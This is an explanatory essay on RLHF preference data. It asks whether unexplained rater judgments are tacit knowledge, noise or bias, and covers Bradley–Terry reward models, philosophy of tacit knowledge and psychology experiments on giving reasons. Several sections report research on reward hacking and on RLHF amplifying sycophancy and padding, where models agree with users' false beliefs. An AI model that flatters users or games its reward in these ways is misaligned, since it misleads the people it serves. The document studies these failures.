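# Tacit and Articulable Preferences as a Training Signal for Language Models

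## How preferences train a language model, and what it means for one to be tacit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgments of its answers. A rater, usually a paid worker, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The recorded choice is a *preference label*. Developers collect thousands of these labels, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the language model until it writes answers that the second model scores highly.

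Raters can explain some of their choices but not others. A rater may prefer an answer because it gets a date right, and say so. The same rater may prefer one line of verse to another and be able to say only that it "reads better". Developers could discard the unexplained labels if they think a judgment without a reason is probably noise or prejudice, or keep them if they think people judge writing better than they can explain it. The better choice depends on what the unexplained labels contain and how training uses them.

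### From a choice to a trained model

Before the method was applied to chatbots, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. About an hour of these comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, though nobody had a clear idea of how to write a formula that rewards a good one. The researchers wanted a method for tasks where people can recognize good behavior even if they can't demonstrate it, so learning from judgments they couldn't fully explain was part of the aim from the start.

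In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. Then, for some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine machine-written answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer.

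Those pairs train the *reward model*, a model that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the difference is 1. σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

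Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels. The penalty for each label is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. Each label changes the two scores in proportion to 1 − P, so the unexpected choice of B changes them almost three times as much as the expected choice of A, and in the opposite direction.

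In the last step, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the earlier, imitation-trained model limits how far the language model can exploit quirks in the scores. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

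The formula takes two texts and a choice between them, with no place for the reason. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes an early interface at the AI company Anthropic where raters could add notes on a conversation and mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale. The reward model's training data reduced the eight points to "chosen" and "rejected". If A is shorter, friendlier and more accurate than B, the label is the same whichever of those qualities moved the rater, and the reward model has to infer what mattered from the pattern across thousands of pairs. The model can learn a quality that no rater could name, provided it appears in the texts often enough, but it can also learn a bias toward long answers in the same way.

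Raters don't always agree. Two of InstructGPT's training raters gave the same verdict about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other raters with 70%. An agreement rate can't show how much of the disagreement comes from taste and how much from carelessness. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. But this assumption applies equally to every pair, so it can't identify the pairs on which people had no view.

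Preference labels are now one of several training signals. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, describes a recipe in three parts: imitation, preference training, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Preference training mostly shapes style and the finer points of what people like, where people find it hardest to give reasons for their preferences. Models now supply many of the labels too, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and machine labels in the latest systems isn't public.

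### Knowing more than one can tell

The standard account of knowledge that is hard to put into words comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognize a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) adds harder cases, such as medical students who can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but can't use that knowledge until they have practiced applying it at the bedside.

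Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. A doctor who recognizes a disease attends to the disease and relies on many small signs without attending to them. Polanyi called the first kind of awareness focal and the second subsidiary, and held that nobody can have both kinds of awareness of the same thing at once. For example, a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. If Polanyi was right, a rater who stops to list the features of an answer may judge it less well while doing so, and experimenters can test this. He allowed, however, that taking a thing apart deepens understanding if one puts it back together afterwards.

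Two of his other remarks apply to raters. He describes an experiment in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of them followed by an electric shock. They learned to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. So a person can judge correctly and explain the judgment incorrectly. He also argued that definitions of things in the world ultimately depend on pointing at examples, from which the learner has to infer the idea. A preference label is much like pointing, because the rater indicates the better text and the reward model has to infer what was better about it.

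In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished two kinds of knowing. According to Julia Tanney's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle used "knowing that" to mean considering a maxim or a recipe in order to guide one's actions, and "knowing how" to mean the ability to act intelligently without doing so. His main argument is a regress. People can follow a rule well or badly, and if following one well always required consulting another, nobody could ever begin.

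The regress applies to written standards for judging text. The rule "Be concise" doesn't supply the skill of judging whether an answer is concise or merely thin, so whoever applies the rule still needs that skill. Philosophers still argue over whether know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the view that it is in 2001, and *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021) calls that view highly contested. The dispute makes little difference to training data, because a rater's label doesn't record the skill behind it, whether that skill consists of unvoiced facts or an ability.

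Polanyi's examples combine several obstacles to putting knowledge into words, which the sociologist Harry Collins separates in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* into relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken for no deep reason. Perhaps someone is keeping a secret, or doesn't realize what the other person needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people's bodies and brains can do but they can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle, though scientists could in principle describe it. Collective tacit knowledge depends on living in a society. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but how imperfect an acceptable loaf can be is a social judgment, and Collins sees no foreseeable way to make such judgments explicit.

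All three kinds of tacit knowledge could influence a preference label. The knowledge is relational when a nurse rejects a medical answer over an abbreviation no ward would use but never thinks to mention it. An ear for rhythm is at least partly somatic, and a sense of how blunt to be with a stranger is collective. Collins observes that the three mostly occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. So when a rater says "I can't explain it", we can't tell from that alone whether a better question would have drawn out the reason.

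*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins's book, raises a serious objection to all this. It argues that tacit knowledge must be both tacit and knowledge, and that it is hard to meet both conditions. In the 1970s, scientists copying an early laser design built in a short electrical lead without knowing that its length mattered. Collins offered this as a case of tacit knowledge. The critique replies that nobody seems to have known anything about the lead, which was short because the scientists had copied a short one.

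The same doubt applies to a rater who happens to choose well. A *tacit preference* therefore has to mean a stable preference that tracks a real feature of the text, for reasons the rater can't state. If that feature changes, the choice should change with it.

### Four things an unexplained label may be

An *unexplained preference* is any label given without a reason. It may be a tacit preference or something else, and these invented examples show four possibilities.

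| What lies behind the label | Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked for the reason | At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | 100 °C. | 90 °C. |
| Tacit preference | Write one line of verse about snow. | All night the snow came down, and no one heard. | The snow came down all night and wasn't heard. |
| Bias the rater would disown | Can I freeze cooked rice? | Yes, you certainly can freeze cooked rice! Just cool it quickly, and then be sure to freeze it the same day. | Yes. Cool it quickly and freeze it the same day. |
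| Non-attitude | Hi | Hello! How can I help? | Hi there! What can I do for you? |

If asked about the boiling point, the rater would have said "the other one is wrong." The preference between the snow lines is harder to explain, because both have ten syllables, the same beat and the same content. An editor might pick the first, pick it again a month later with the order reversed, and find that other editors agree, but be able to say only that it sounds better. A critic might say more, suggesting that "no one" puts an absent listener into the line, while "wasn't heard" mentions no listener at all. If other people can use that remark to judge new lines, the preference has become *articulable*, meaning its grounds can be put into words well enough for someone else to apply them. It was still tacit for the editor, who couldn't explain it.

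In the rice example, the two answers give the same advice, and the rater chose the longer one because of its padding. The rater would take the choice back if shown this. A rater who on reflection still wants a chatty answer has an ordinary preference, not a bias. Lambert's list of common biases in preference data includes length, formatting, the opening words of an answer, and flattery of the user's opinions. Asking raters for reasons won't necessarily reveal these biases, since the rice rater could easily have written "more thorough".

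A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who holds no real opinion on the question. The idea goes back to Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, which found that many people gave answers that looked nearly random when asked the same political question months apart. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to preference data, using a routine greeting as an example of content that gives a rater nothing to prefer. It also describes an intermediate case, the constructed preference, which a rater assembles on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference carries some information but shifts with the context, so these categories are not sharply separated.

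All four rows have the same form in the training file, so telling them apart takes different checks: asking the reason for the choice, repeating the comparison in reverse order, and removing padding from the responses. A tacit preference should stay the same under the last two. A steady bias also stays the same when the comparison is repeated, so consistency alone can't establish that a judgment is sound. Audits that sort real labels into these kinds have to check for both inconsistency and bias.

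### Three uses of reasons

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers and give an adequate reason for 600 of their choices. A developer who values reasons could use this data in three different ways.

*Explained-only training* keeps the 600 explained labels and discards the other 400. It would discard every label in an ordinary dataset, where nobody asked for reasons, so it makes sense only where raters had the chance to explain themselves. The developer could instead keep all 1,000 labels and add the 600 *rationales*, the raters' written reasons, as extra training material. A third option is to set the labels aside and write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a person, a model or a program uses to score each answer. In a very simple case from Lambert, a prompt asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, and a few lines of code can check which of two poems complies.

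Explained-only training also differs from the filter that Ghafouri and colleagues propose, which excludes or downweights labels that look like non-attitudes because the rater's answers are inconsistent. The editor with the snow lines would pass their filter but fail the explained-only one. The rice rater, who can offer "more thorough" as a reason, might pass both.

Evidence for one of these uses often doesn't support another. The case for discarding the 400 unexplained labels depends on how their errors are distributed, not just on whether they are less reliable than the 600 explained ones. Labels that are right 60% of the time still help a reward model that averages over thousands of them if the errors are scattered, but more labels only reinforce errors that all lean the same way. An experiment in which rationales improve a reward model supports adding rationales, but such an experiment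 usually keeps the unexplained labels too, so it can't show that dropping them would help.

Rubrics call for another measurement, the *articulability gap*, which is how much better a model trained directly on texts and judgments predicts preferences than a model given only written criteria. A wide gap is a reason not to replace labels with a rubric, but it doesn't prove that the preferences missing from the criteria reflect good judgment, since an unstated liking for padding shared by raters would also widen it. Giving reasons may also change what people choose, as Polanyi's example of the batsman suggests. This would distort choices in the first two uses, where raters explain each choice as they make it. Rubrics can avoid this problem because they can be written after the comparisons are over.

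## Theoretical arguments: what is lost and gained by discarding unexplained preferences

When a rater compares answers A and B, we can write A's apparent advantage as a sum of four parts:

d = s + t + b + e

Here s is A's advantage in qualities the rater could state, such as accuracy, and t is its advantage in qualities the rater perceives but can't state, such as rhythm. The term b is the pull of biases the rater would disown, such as a liking for padding, and e is random error from misread sentences, stray clicks and the near-random answers of people with no opinion. The rater picks A when d is above zero.

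Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, use a similar sum. They split a preference into what a program can verify, what a rubric can express, a remaining articulability gap, and a term for noise and personal taste. Their formula has no term for bias because they try to find and remove misleading features, such as the time of day someone posted a text, before they measure the gap. Bias needs its own term here because the argument for discarding labels depends largely on it.

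Explained-only training affects the four parts differently. It keeps almost all of the stateable quality, because a rater who chose an answer for its correct date can say so. Random error shrinks, because someone who clicked without reading will struggle to write an adequate reason. Bias shrinks less, because the filter removes the choices of biased raters who can't think of a justification, but not those of the rice rater who writes "more thorough".

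Discarding unexplained preferences does the most harm to what the reward model learns about tacit qualities such as rhythm. Explained labels still contain some evidence about rhythm, since the texts they compare can differ in it. But raters can usually explain a choice when one answer has a large stateable advantage, and that advantage then nearly decides the choice by itself. Suppose answer A's stateable advantage is worth 3 points on the reward model's scale, which gives a 95% chance that the rater picks A. One more point for better rhythm raises the chance to 98%. If the answers are equal in stateable quality, the same point raises it from 50% to 73%, which is much easier to detect. A developer would need five or six times as many lopsided pairs as even ones to learn the value of rhythm equally precisely, and explained-only training tends to discard the even ones.

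### Random error averages out, but bias doesn't

If 101 raters independently judge the same pair of answers, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, and adding raters will make the majority less accurate.

Training data seldom includes a hundred votes on one pair, but reward models pool evidence from similar pairs, which has much the same effect. If raters flip a quarter of their choices at random, a true 80% preference for one answer shows up as 65%, which is weaker but still favors the same answer. In general, random flips at a rate ε shrink the preference's distance from 50% by a factor of 1 − 2ε. For closely matched answers, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 4 times as many at a flip rate of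 25% and 25 times as many at 40%.

Experiments show the same tolerance. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers replaced a growing share of reward models' training labels with random ones. The average score on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, was 0.804 with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50% and 0.722 with 75%. It fell to 0.532, close to chance, only when all the labels were random. Scores on hard chat questions and reasoning fell more than scores on safety, where the difference between a good and a bad answer may be clearer.

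A developer who knows the error rate can even correct for it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for a version that allows for flipped labels:

corrected penalty = [(1 − ε) × penalty for the label as recorded − ε × penalty for the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

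At a flip rate of 40%, the corrected penalty is three times the recorded label's penalty minus twice the reversed label's. At 50%, the denominator is zero because the labels carry no information. The correction assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that in preference data this chance typically depends on the item, with ambiguous prompts producing more disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some inconsistencies depend systematically on the conditions in which raters answer, so pooling may not remove them.

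Treating bias as random error can lead to the wrong conclusion about what people want. If a bias repeatedly stops someone from choosing an option they would prefer, an observer may infer that the person doesn't want it (*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, 2015). The paper instead models false beliefs and specific biases, and infers them together with the preferences. But researchers can do this only for biases they can describe in advance.

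### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels, and raters gave adequate reasons for 6,000 of them. Of those 6,000, 85% match a considered verdict, which is the choice a rater would stand by after a second look and a warning about padding. Of the other 4,000, 60% match.

Information theory gives one measure of what each group is worth. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one, a label that is right with probability p carries 1 − H(p) bits, where

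H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A label carries one bit of information if it is always right and none if it is right half the time. The last two rows of the table show one way the 4,000 unexplained labels might divide.

| Labels | Number | Match with considered verdict | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | 6,000 | 85% | 0.390 | 2,341 |
| Unexplained, taken together | 4,000 | 60% | 0.029 | 116 |
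| Unexplained: tacit preferences | 2,000 | 80% | 0.278 | 556 |
| Unexplained: biased | 2,000 | 40% | 0.029 | 58 |

The unexplained labels make up 40% of the data but contain only about 5% of the information (116 of roughly 2,460 bits), so discarding them appears to lose little.

But the 60% could be the average of 2,000 tacit preferences that are right 80% of the time and 2,000 biased labels that are right 40% of the time. If a developer could separate them, the tacit preferences alone would provide 556 bits, almost five times as much as the mixture. With the biased labels removed, the tacit preferences would supply about 19% of all the information. The biased labels would also provide 58 bits if the developer knew to reverse them.

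A developer who can't separate tacit labels from biased ones trains on both. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that ordinary preference training on data from different, unrecorded sources amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the total number of rivals it beats across all voters. Tacit and biased labels therefore both affect the scores, though nobody decided that the biased ones should. The paper's method estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range can reveal a hidden split in the labels without showing which side is right.

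Counting bits also treats all labels as interchangeable. Suppose the explained labels are all about accuracy and format, and the tacit ones are about rhythm and tone. Then the 2,341 bits contain almost nothing about rhythm, and a developer who discards the tacit labels loses only 5% of the information but nearly all the evidence about rhythm. The biased labels may be just as concentrated. If they all concern padding, they show a 60% preference for it, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Collecting 200,000 such labels would reduce the margin to about 0.2 points without changing the 60% estimate.

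Average accuracy therefore isn't enough to decide whether to discard the unexplained labels. The developer also needs to know whether the errors in those labels tend in the same direction, and whether the labels cover qualities that the explained ones miss.

The example also assumed that the considered verdict was known, but it can't be inferred from the labels alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behavior into a person's wants and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. They prove that very different combinations of the two fit the same behavior equally well. The person may want what they chose, want the opposite and fail every time, or want nothing and act from habit.

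Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these absurd explanations are among the simplest. That claim depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity, but the basic ambiguity remains whichever language is used. In the rice example, the same labels fit a rater who likes padding and one who dislikes it but mistakes it for substance. To choose between them, a developer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, for instance that a rater who takes back a choice after seeing the padding had made a mistake. They note that people often agree about when others are irrational, so such assumptions needn't be eccentric.

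### What happens when the reward omits a quality

If discarding labels removes rhythm from the reward, the language model could get worse at rhythm, not just fail to improve. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how this could happen. In its mathematical model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but a machine's reward covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value, and the machine keeps raising its reward as far as it can.

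If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Otherwise, the machine could still score higher by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

Their main theorem describes when this leaves the person worse off. For any level of well-being, however low, the person will end up below it if an omitted attribute's minimum value is low enough. This is guaranteed exactly when a condition called compactness holds, which means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

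Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best arrangement sets each at 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the reward covers only revenue and engagement, and nothing can fall below zero. Revenue and engagement then rise to about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and the total is 14.1. The floor of zero limits the loss, which could be unlimited only if some attribute could fall far below zero.

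Whether the theorem applies to a tacit quality such as rhythm depends on four things:

- **Whether the reward ignores it.** A rubric with no entry for rhythm comes close. A reward model trained on explained labels reads whole texts, and may pick up some rhythm if the winning answers tend to have it.
- **Whether there is a trade-off.** Adding a qualification to every sentence may improve accuracy and ruin the rhythm. But if clear sentences also tend to sound good, rewarding clarity will improve both.
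- **How bad it can get.** Flat prose hardly matters in an answer about the boiling point of water. A callous tone toward someone in mourning could outweigh everything else in the answer.
- **How hard the developer optimizes.** The theorem concerns optimization carried to its limit, whereas RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the harm disappears if the machine holds every omitted attribute at its starting level. The drift penalty is a loose version of this, since it restrains change in general but doesn't specifically protect rhythm. People can also revise the reward at short intervals, so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes no resources and doesn't move too far between revisions. For a tacit quality, somebody has to notice that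 the prose has become flat, and they may be unable to say how they know.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reaches a milder result. It builds on a 1991 paper in which the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's version, a language model divides limited effort among several qualities, guided partly by the reward and partly by the designer's real goal.

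For example, suppose accuracy and rhythm matter equally, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split of effort is then best. If the reward covers only accuracy, and the reward and the real goal influence training equally, 80% of the effort goes to accuracy and 20% to rhythm, and total quality falls by about 5%. Rhythm gets worse but doesn't collapse, which is a more plausible picture of a language model after moderate training. Spangher and colleagues observed a similar loss. The more they emphasized written criteria in a preference model, the more unarticulated preference it lost, but the reverse didn't happen.

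### What happens when the reward contains a bias

Keeping the unexplained labels is also risky. In Wang and Huang's model, an AI system puts too much effort into qualities that the reward overvalues. Their examples are long answers and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how optimization enlarges such a bias. In the idealized form of RLHF that they analyze, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimization. Suppose raters choose padded answers over concise ones 60% of the time. The reward model then scores padded answers about 0.41 points higher. If half the language model's answers start out padded, and the answers score alike in other respects, the share of padded answers changes like this:

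| Strength of optimization (β) | Share of padded answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

A mild leaning among raters can thus become a nearly universal habit in the model.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions. For every question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. They also had a language model write several answers to a question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where endorsing answers scored higher on average, and less common where correcting answers did.

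The study didn't separate labels with reasons from labels without them, so it doesn't show that discarding unexplained labels would help. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters may favor agreement because it feels supportive, while others may share the user's mistake. A rater who shares the mistake can easily write "this answer is correct" as a reason, so training only on explained labels would keep that label.

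One proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The right penalty provably stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the result of training as little as possible. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when an answer agrees only by implication. Still, a developer who can name and detect a bias can penalize it without discarding labels. The case for discarding unexplained preferences is stronger for biases that nobody has identified yet, provided that raters can't find respectable reasons for them.

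### The argument from accountability

Another argument for training only on explained preferences doesn't depend on accuracy. Chatbots influence a great many people, who may be entitled to know why raters preferred one kind of answer. A written reason lets others examine the rater's judgment, which a click alone does not. Suppose a rater rejects a medical answer because "it tells the patient to stop taking a prescribed drug". Anyone can check whether the answer does that, a doctor can contest whether it was bad advice, and the developer can decide whether to endorse the reason as a general policy.

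*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares raters with judges. Both apply broad principles to particular cases and have to weigh principles that conflict. But legal precedent develops slowly, case by case, which leaves time for review and correction. Raters work without such oversight, and a deployed model can repeat their judgments across millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues warn that the process could become a "kangaroo court" and call for datasets that record raters' reasons.

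They also tested how often raters depart from stated principles. GPT-4o compared pairs of answers against 21 principles, one at a time. When at least one principle favored an answer and none opposed it, human raters still chose the other answer in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14–20% of cases in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset.

The figures can't show that these choices were arbitrary, as Buyl and colleagues call them. GPT-4o may have misapplied a principle, or a rater may have noticed something that the 21 principles leave out. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) observes that principles such as "avoid harm" and "respect free speech" don't specify how to trade one off against the other. A rater who cites one of them therefore hasn't explained why it should take priority. Buyl and colleagues accept that some discretion is necessary and that principles alone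 aren't enough. Their proposal supports asking raters for reasons, which a developer can do without deleting the labels that lack them.

Demanding reasons can also do damage. *Transparency is Surveillance*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes how this happens when experts must justify themselves to outsiders. One example is the National Endowment for the Arts, an American public funder. Members of Congress accused it of mishandling money because the plays it supported sold too few tickets. Anyone can read box-office figures without the expertise needed to judge artistic merit.

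Nguyen distinguishes three effects of such pressure, and each has a counterpart among raters. An editor who prefers one line about snow by ear might write "clearer" because the form requires a reason. Nguyen calls this deception, though people can also do it unknowingly, like the people in Polanyi's shock experiment who named the wrong syllables. The label is still sound even though the reason is false. Under limitation, the editor makes only choices that come with a presentable reason. Under guidance, the editor starts to look for features that are easy to cite and judges by them. The worked example ignored that limitation and guidance change the labels themselves. If these two effects are common, the 6,000 explained labels may be worse than if nobody had asked for reasons.

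How far Nguyen's argument applies to preference data depends on the raters. His example of an expert is a pediatrician who can tell at a glance that a baby is sick. A hurried contractor comparing two chatbot answers may have no such skill to protect. Nguyen grants that transparency exposes bias and error, and thinks it is most justified when the people being scrutinized are likely to be biased and their overseers are careful. He also finds it less intrusive when experts explain themselves to other experts. An editor might understand another editor's comment that a line "goes slack", even though a general reader would learn nothing from it.

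People can also take responsibility for a judgment without stating its grounds. The editor can return to the snow lines after a month, listen to objections and still stand by the choice. Others can examine the editor's record to see whether the editor makes the same judgments again and whether other good editors share them. A good record is some assurance that the judgment is sound, although people can stand just as firmly by a prejudice. It is less useful to someone who wants to dispute the result, because it gives them no premise to argue with. That is a serious problem when the answer concerns whether a political accusation is fair, though it matters little for a line of verse.

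A rule that counts only explained judgments gives more influence to people who explain themselves well. Political theorists have made a similar objection to deliberative democracy, the view that political decisions should rest on reasons citizens offer one another. Scudder (2015) reports that Iris Young and Lynn Sanders both argue that admitting only rational argument favors some groups over others.

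Discarding unexplained preferences could greatly change whose judgments make up the training data. Suppose two equally accurate raters each judge 1,000 pairs. One writes fluently and explains 900 choices, while the other works in a second language and explains 400. If the developer keeps only the explained choices, the fluent rater's share of the labels rises from 50% to 69%. Counting each of the other rater's remaining labels 2.25 times would restore the balance, but it wouldn't recover the 600 judgments that rater couldn't explain, or any tacit preferences among them.

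## Laboratory experiments on giving reasons

Asking raters for reasons can cause two problems. The request may change the rater's choice, which makes the label unreliable. Or the rater may choose as before but give a reason that had little to do with the choice. The label is then still sound, but the reason misleads a developer who uses it to filter labels or write a rubric. Psychologists have studied both effects since the 1970s, mostly with consumer goods, faces and moral stories.

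### When asking for reasons changes the judgment

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 college students to rate strawberry jams that expert tasters had already ranked. Some students only tasted and rated five jams, while others also analyzed why they liked or disliked each one. According to Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*, the correlation with the experts' rankings was 0.55 for the students who only tasted and rated the jams, and 0.11 for those who also analyzed their reasons.

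In a second experiment, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analyzed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Wilson and Schooler found that both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. They proposed that looking for reasons can draw attention to features that don't deserve much weight, whereas evaluating every attribute can make people's judgments more moderate, so that the options look more alike. Raters who score accuracy, tone and length separately before giving an overall verdict are doing something similar to evaluating every attribute, which might make their preferences less distinct even if they never have to give a reason.

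Disagreeing with experts isn't necessarily a mistake, since a student can enjoy a jam that experts rate badly. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore tested whether people were happy with their own choices later. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. The experimenter threw the written reasons away, so the women didn't have to satisfy a reader. All the women then rated the posters and, in private, chose one to take home.

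Of the 21 women who gave no reasons, 20 (95%) took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who gave reasons (64%). A Bradley–Terry reward model would score art posters 3.0 points above humorous ones if trained only on the first group's choices, but only 0.56 points above if trained only on the second group's.

An average of 25 days later, a caller asked the women whether they still had the poster, had hung it up, and planned to keep it. The caller also asked how much they liked it and how much they would sell it for. On a standardized scale of satisfaction, the women who had given reasons averaged −0.26 and the others 0.26, although both groups had liked their chosen posters about equally on the day of the choice.

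The written reasons suggest how this happened. The women listed about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 against 0.92), although the control group mostly disliked those posters. The appeal of a funny caption is easier to describe than that of a Monet. The attitude implied by a woman's reasons correlated with her ratings a few minutes later, at 0.93 on average. The experimenters assigned the women to groups at random, so the difference between the groups suggests that writing reasons changed their opinions. The correlation alone would not show this, because the women could have written reasons to fit what they already felt.

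Among the women who took an art poster, those who had given reasons were also less satisfied (−0.10 against 0.23). Jokes may wear off faster than paintings, whatever led someone to choose them, but that wouldn't explain this difference. The difference is also hard to explain on Wilson and colleagues' account, in which people whose choice hadn't changed had nothing to regret. With only 14 and 19 women in these two groups, the study can't settle the matter.

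Putting something into words can also interfere with recognizing it, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In a 1990 experiment by Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, people watched a video of a bank robbery, then some wrote a description of the robber while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who described the robber were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup.

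Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the test in laboratories across ten countries, using a protocol they had published in advance. The protocol accidentally reversed two of the tasks, so they ran the experiment in both orders:

| Order of tasks after the video | Laboratories | Loss in correct identifications (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
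| Description, 20-minute crossword, lineup | 31 | 4 points (1 to 7) |
| 20-minute crossword, description, lineup | 22 | 16 points (12 to 20) |

The effect is therefore real, and it is much larger when people describe the robber just before the lineup. No single one of the 31 laboratories could have detected the 4-point loss.

It is less clear that describing a face damages memory. The robber was in every lineup, so anyone who answered "not present" out of caution was counted as wrong. Describers who failed to pick him gave that answer more often than the control group did. Alogna and colleagues couldn't tell whether writing a description had distorted people's memories or made them reluctant to choose. A rater usually has both answers on the screen, so memory loss should matter less than in a lineup. Greater caution could still matter if the annotation form lets raters declare a tie.

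### When the reason isn't the cause

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their experiments, recounted by Wu (2026) in *Aligning to Illusions*, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. They cited differences in quality that didn't exist. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by naming whatever cause seems plausible, much as an outsider would.

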